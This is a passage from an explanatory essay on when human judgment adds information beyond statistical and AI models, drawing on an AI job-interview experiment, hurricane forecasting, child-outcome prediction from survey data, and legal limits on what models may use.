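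Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did well because it was consistent. When many recruiters conduct interviews, differences in their questions make similar applicants look different. The AI asked more uniform questions while still responding to each person. Slightly more of its interviews were complete (42%, compared with 39%), and applicants' answers had more of the features associated with job offers in interviews conducted by humans.

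But when the AI had done the interview, the recruiters also gave the interview less weight and the language test more. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, people who conducted an interview made worse use of a good statistical predictor. The company may therefore have gained partly because its recruiters had no personal impression of the applicant to distract them from the test.

Either explanation counts against the idea that an interviewer learns important things that a transcript can't capture. Recruiters who did their own interviews had the recording and had also taken part in the conversation, about a quarter of the time in person. If taking part had told them much about who would last, their hires should have stayed longer. But these were scripted interviews of 10 to 20 minutes for entry-level jobs. People also made the final decisions, so the experiment shows that a machine can gather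 the information for a decision like this but didn't test whether a machine could make it.

Recruiters seem to learn things from AI interviews that they don't learn from résumés. In the first experiment in *Better Together* (2025), a company advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. Recruiters who saw a report on the interview chose people with weaker résumés but stronger skills than recruiters who saw only the résumé did. Because the AI had assessed those skills itself, the result shows that the reports influenced recruiters' choices, but not that the recruiters chose better workers.

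### Hurricane forecasters and their best model

Hurricane forecasters find out within days how good their predictions were, while hiring managers and recruiters rarely do, so forecasters should be much better judges of when to depart from a model. The US National Hurricane Center began working with an AI model from Google DeepMind in the 2025 season. The center's forecasters weigh the output of many models before issuing an official forecast.

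That season, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecasts did. If the forecasters received the model's output in time, they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. In that case, their departures from it made their path forecasts worse on average, as with Sarbin's counselors, even though the forecasters are experts who get quick feedback. A single season has few storms, so the model's lead could easily grow or shrink over more seasons.

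This contest provides less evidence about private information than the hiring experiment does, because forecasters and models work from much the same measurements of the atmosphere, and forecasters have no additional source comparable to an interview. As in the bakery example when nothing is happening locally, a forecaster's personal judgment deserves almost no weight. A doctor or a tutor can still learn things that no instrument has measured, like the radiologists who made good use of context their AI lacked.

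### Facts nobody wrote down

However well a model reads, it can't use a fact that nobody has recorded. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) show how much even a very detailed record can leave unexplained. They used more than 15,000 pieces of information about American children, collected between birth and age 9, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions, health and household income. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models and tested the most promising one on families left out of its training data.

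The models could barely predict the typical outcome. The median share of variation they explained was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes they did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The elaborate models also improved very little on an equation with a single input, by a median of 0.01.

Some of the other 97% may be context that a person who knew the family could have supplied. But a lot can happen to a child between 9 and 15, and nobody, including the family, could have known about most of it in advance. Survey answers also contain errors that no forecaster could predict. Assuming that context accounts for all of the 97% would repeat the mistake Highhouse's employers made about job performance. Cantrell and colleagues did not ask any people to make forecasts, so their results don't show how much a teacher or a grandparent could have added.

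Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of government records, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A friend of a couple would also have known this and could have beaten the model that used the government records, but only until somebody thought to ask the couple. Many of the facts that seem to need a human observer are probably missing because no form asks for them, as was the case with the applicant's night job.

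### Facts people tell only to a person

People may also tell a sympathetic listener things they would keep from a machine. In the hiring experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. A human interviewer might have learned more about these people.

Most applicants didn't seem to mind the AI. They found its interviews less natural than those with human recruiters but rated the two about the same for comfort and stress, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. That figure may overstate its appeal, because the AI telephoned anyone who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to decide. Applicants who chose it also had lower test scores on average. Jabarian and Henkel did not find that the AI left recruiters with less useful information. But applicants for a call-centre job have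 little to hide that bears on whether they will stay for a month, so this result may not apply to patients describing an addiction or a violent partner.

There is little evidence on sensitive subjects, and not all of it favours human interviewers. *MimiTalk* (2025) compares 121 interviews by an AI system with 1,271 human interviews from an existing collection, and also describes ten researchers who conducted both kinds. The AI drew out more candid views on sensitive topics, while human interviewers were better at capturing emotional and cultural nuance. The study did not randomly assign people to the two large sets of interviews, so some of the difference may come from who was interviewed and why. It is also unclear whether the nuance would have improved any prediction.

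An interviewer that gets people to talk can also change what they think. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs. Those who talked to a chatbot, which could ask up to three follow-up questions, gave more information than those who filled in an ordinary survey, but the conversation may have influenced their opinions. If it did, a forecast of how they would have voted without the interview could become less accurate even though the interviewer knew more. Human interviewers can influence opinions too.

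### Facts the model may not use

Legal and privacy restrictions keep other facts from models, even when the facts have been recorded. This gives a person an advantage only if the person can still learn them. Genetic data is one example. In Wolfram's results, adding it to the essays and the teachers' ratings raised the share of variation in education explained from about 0.31 to 0.38, a larger gain than from adding the essays to the ratings. Researchers need special permission to study this data, but a teacher can't see a child's DNA either, so withholding it makes the model less accurate without giving the teacher any information the model lacks.

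A doctor is in a stronger position when a rule allows doctors, but not the hospital's model, to read confidential notes. The doctor will have information the model lacks for as long as the rule lasts, though whether it leads to better predictions depends on how well the doctor uses it.

The hardest cases involve facts that nobody is supposed to use. Suppose an employer forbids its hiring model to consider pregnancy, but an interviewer sees that an applicant is pregnant and correctly expects her to take leave. The interviewer may then predict attendance better than the model by using context it lacks, but this would defeat the purpose of the rule. In the hiring experiment, 5.98% of surveyed applicants who had a human interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those who had the AI. These figures measure applicants' perceptions and don't show whether any recruiter's forecast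 became more accurate as a result. They do suggest that human interviewers take in some information that employers would be better off without.
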